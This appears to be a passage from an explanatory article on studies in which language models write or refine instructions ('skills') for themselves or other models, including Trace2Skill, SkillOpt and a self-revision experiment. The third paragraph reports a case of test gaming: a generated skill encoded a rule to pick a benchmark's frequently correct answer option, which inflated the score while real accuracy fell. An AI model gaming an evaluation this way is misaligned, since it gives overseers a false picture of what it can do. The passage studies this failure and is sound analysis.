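People can act as the teacher, and they may not need to write much. The human-written skills in the study were 17 to 85 words long, and Trace2Skill's own versions did not beat them on five of seven benchmarks. On SQuAD, an 18-word instruction to use only the passage and give the shortest answer raised Qwen's score by 66.2 points with the simplest harness. The gain shrank to 2.2 points when the harness enforced a short answer, so the instruction had mostly corrected the format. Human explanations of faults, like those Olausson and colleagues collected, are harder to obtain, and as models improve, fewer people will be able to find the remaining errors.

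A general guide to diagnosis can replace some of a teacher's work. After the rewriting experiment, Yang and colleagues let seven models revise their own skills over five rounds, using records of their runs and the results of an automatic check. All seven finished 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with the guide than without it. If the guide made no difference, the chance of all seven scoring higher with it would be 1 in 128. Without the guide, Gemma-4-E4B never matched the score of its original skill. But the models still had some help from a teacher, because the researchers had written the guide in advance with assistance from Claude Opus 5.

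Test scores can also guide a model that has no teacher, but shortcuts can raise them as readily as sound advice. On the mathematics benchmark, one answer option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was correct every time. The skill that Trace2Skill produced contained a rule for choosing it. Qwen's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on those questions and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the rest, so its overall score rose from about 35% to 56%. Testing on a second set of questions with the same flaw would not have exposed the problem, but an independent reader of the rule might have noticed it.

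A weaker model can sometimes write useful rules for a stronger one. The SkillOpt instructions that Qwen wrote raised the three larger models' average score on the operating procedures by 3.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, rose from 69.9% to 72.6% with the simplest harness. Qwen had runs with scores to learn from, and even a model that often skips a step in a procedure may be able to describe that step easily. Jin and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol with the instructions it had written, so we don't know whether the strongest model in the study would have improved most with its own instructions.
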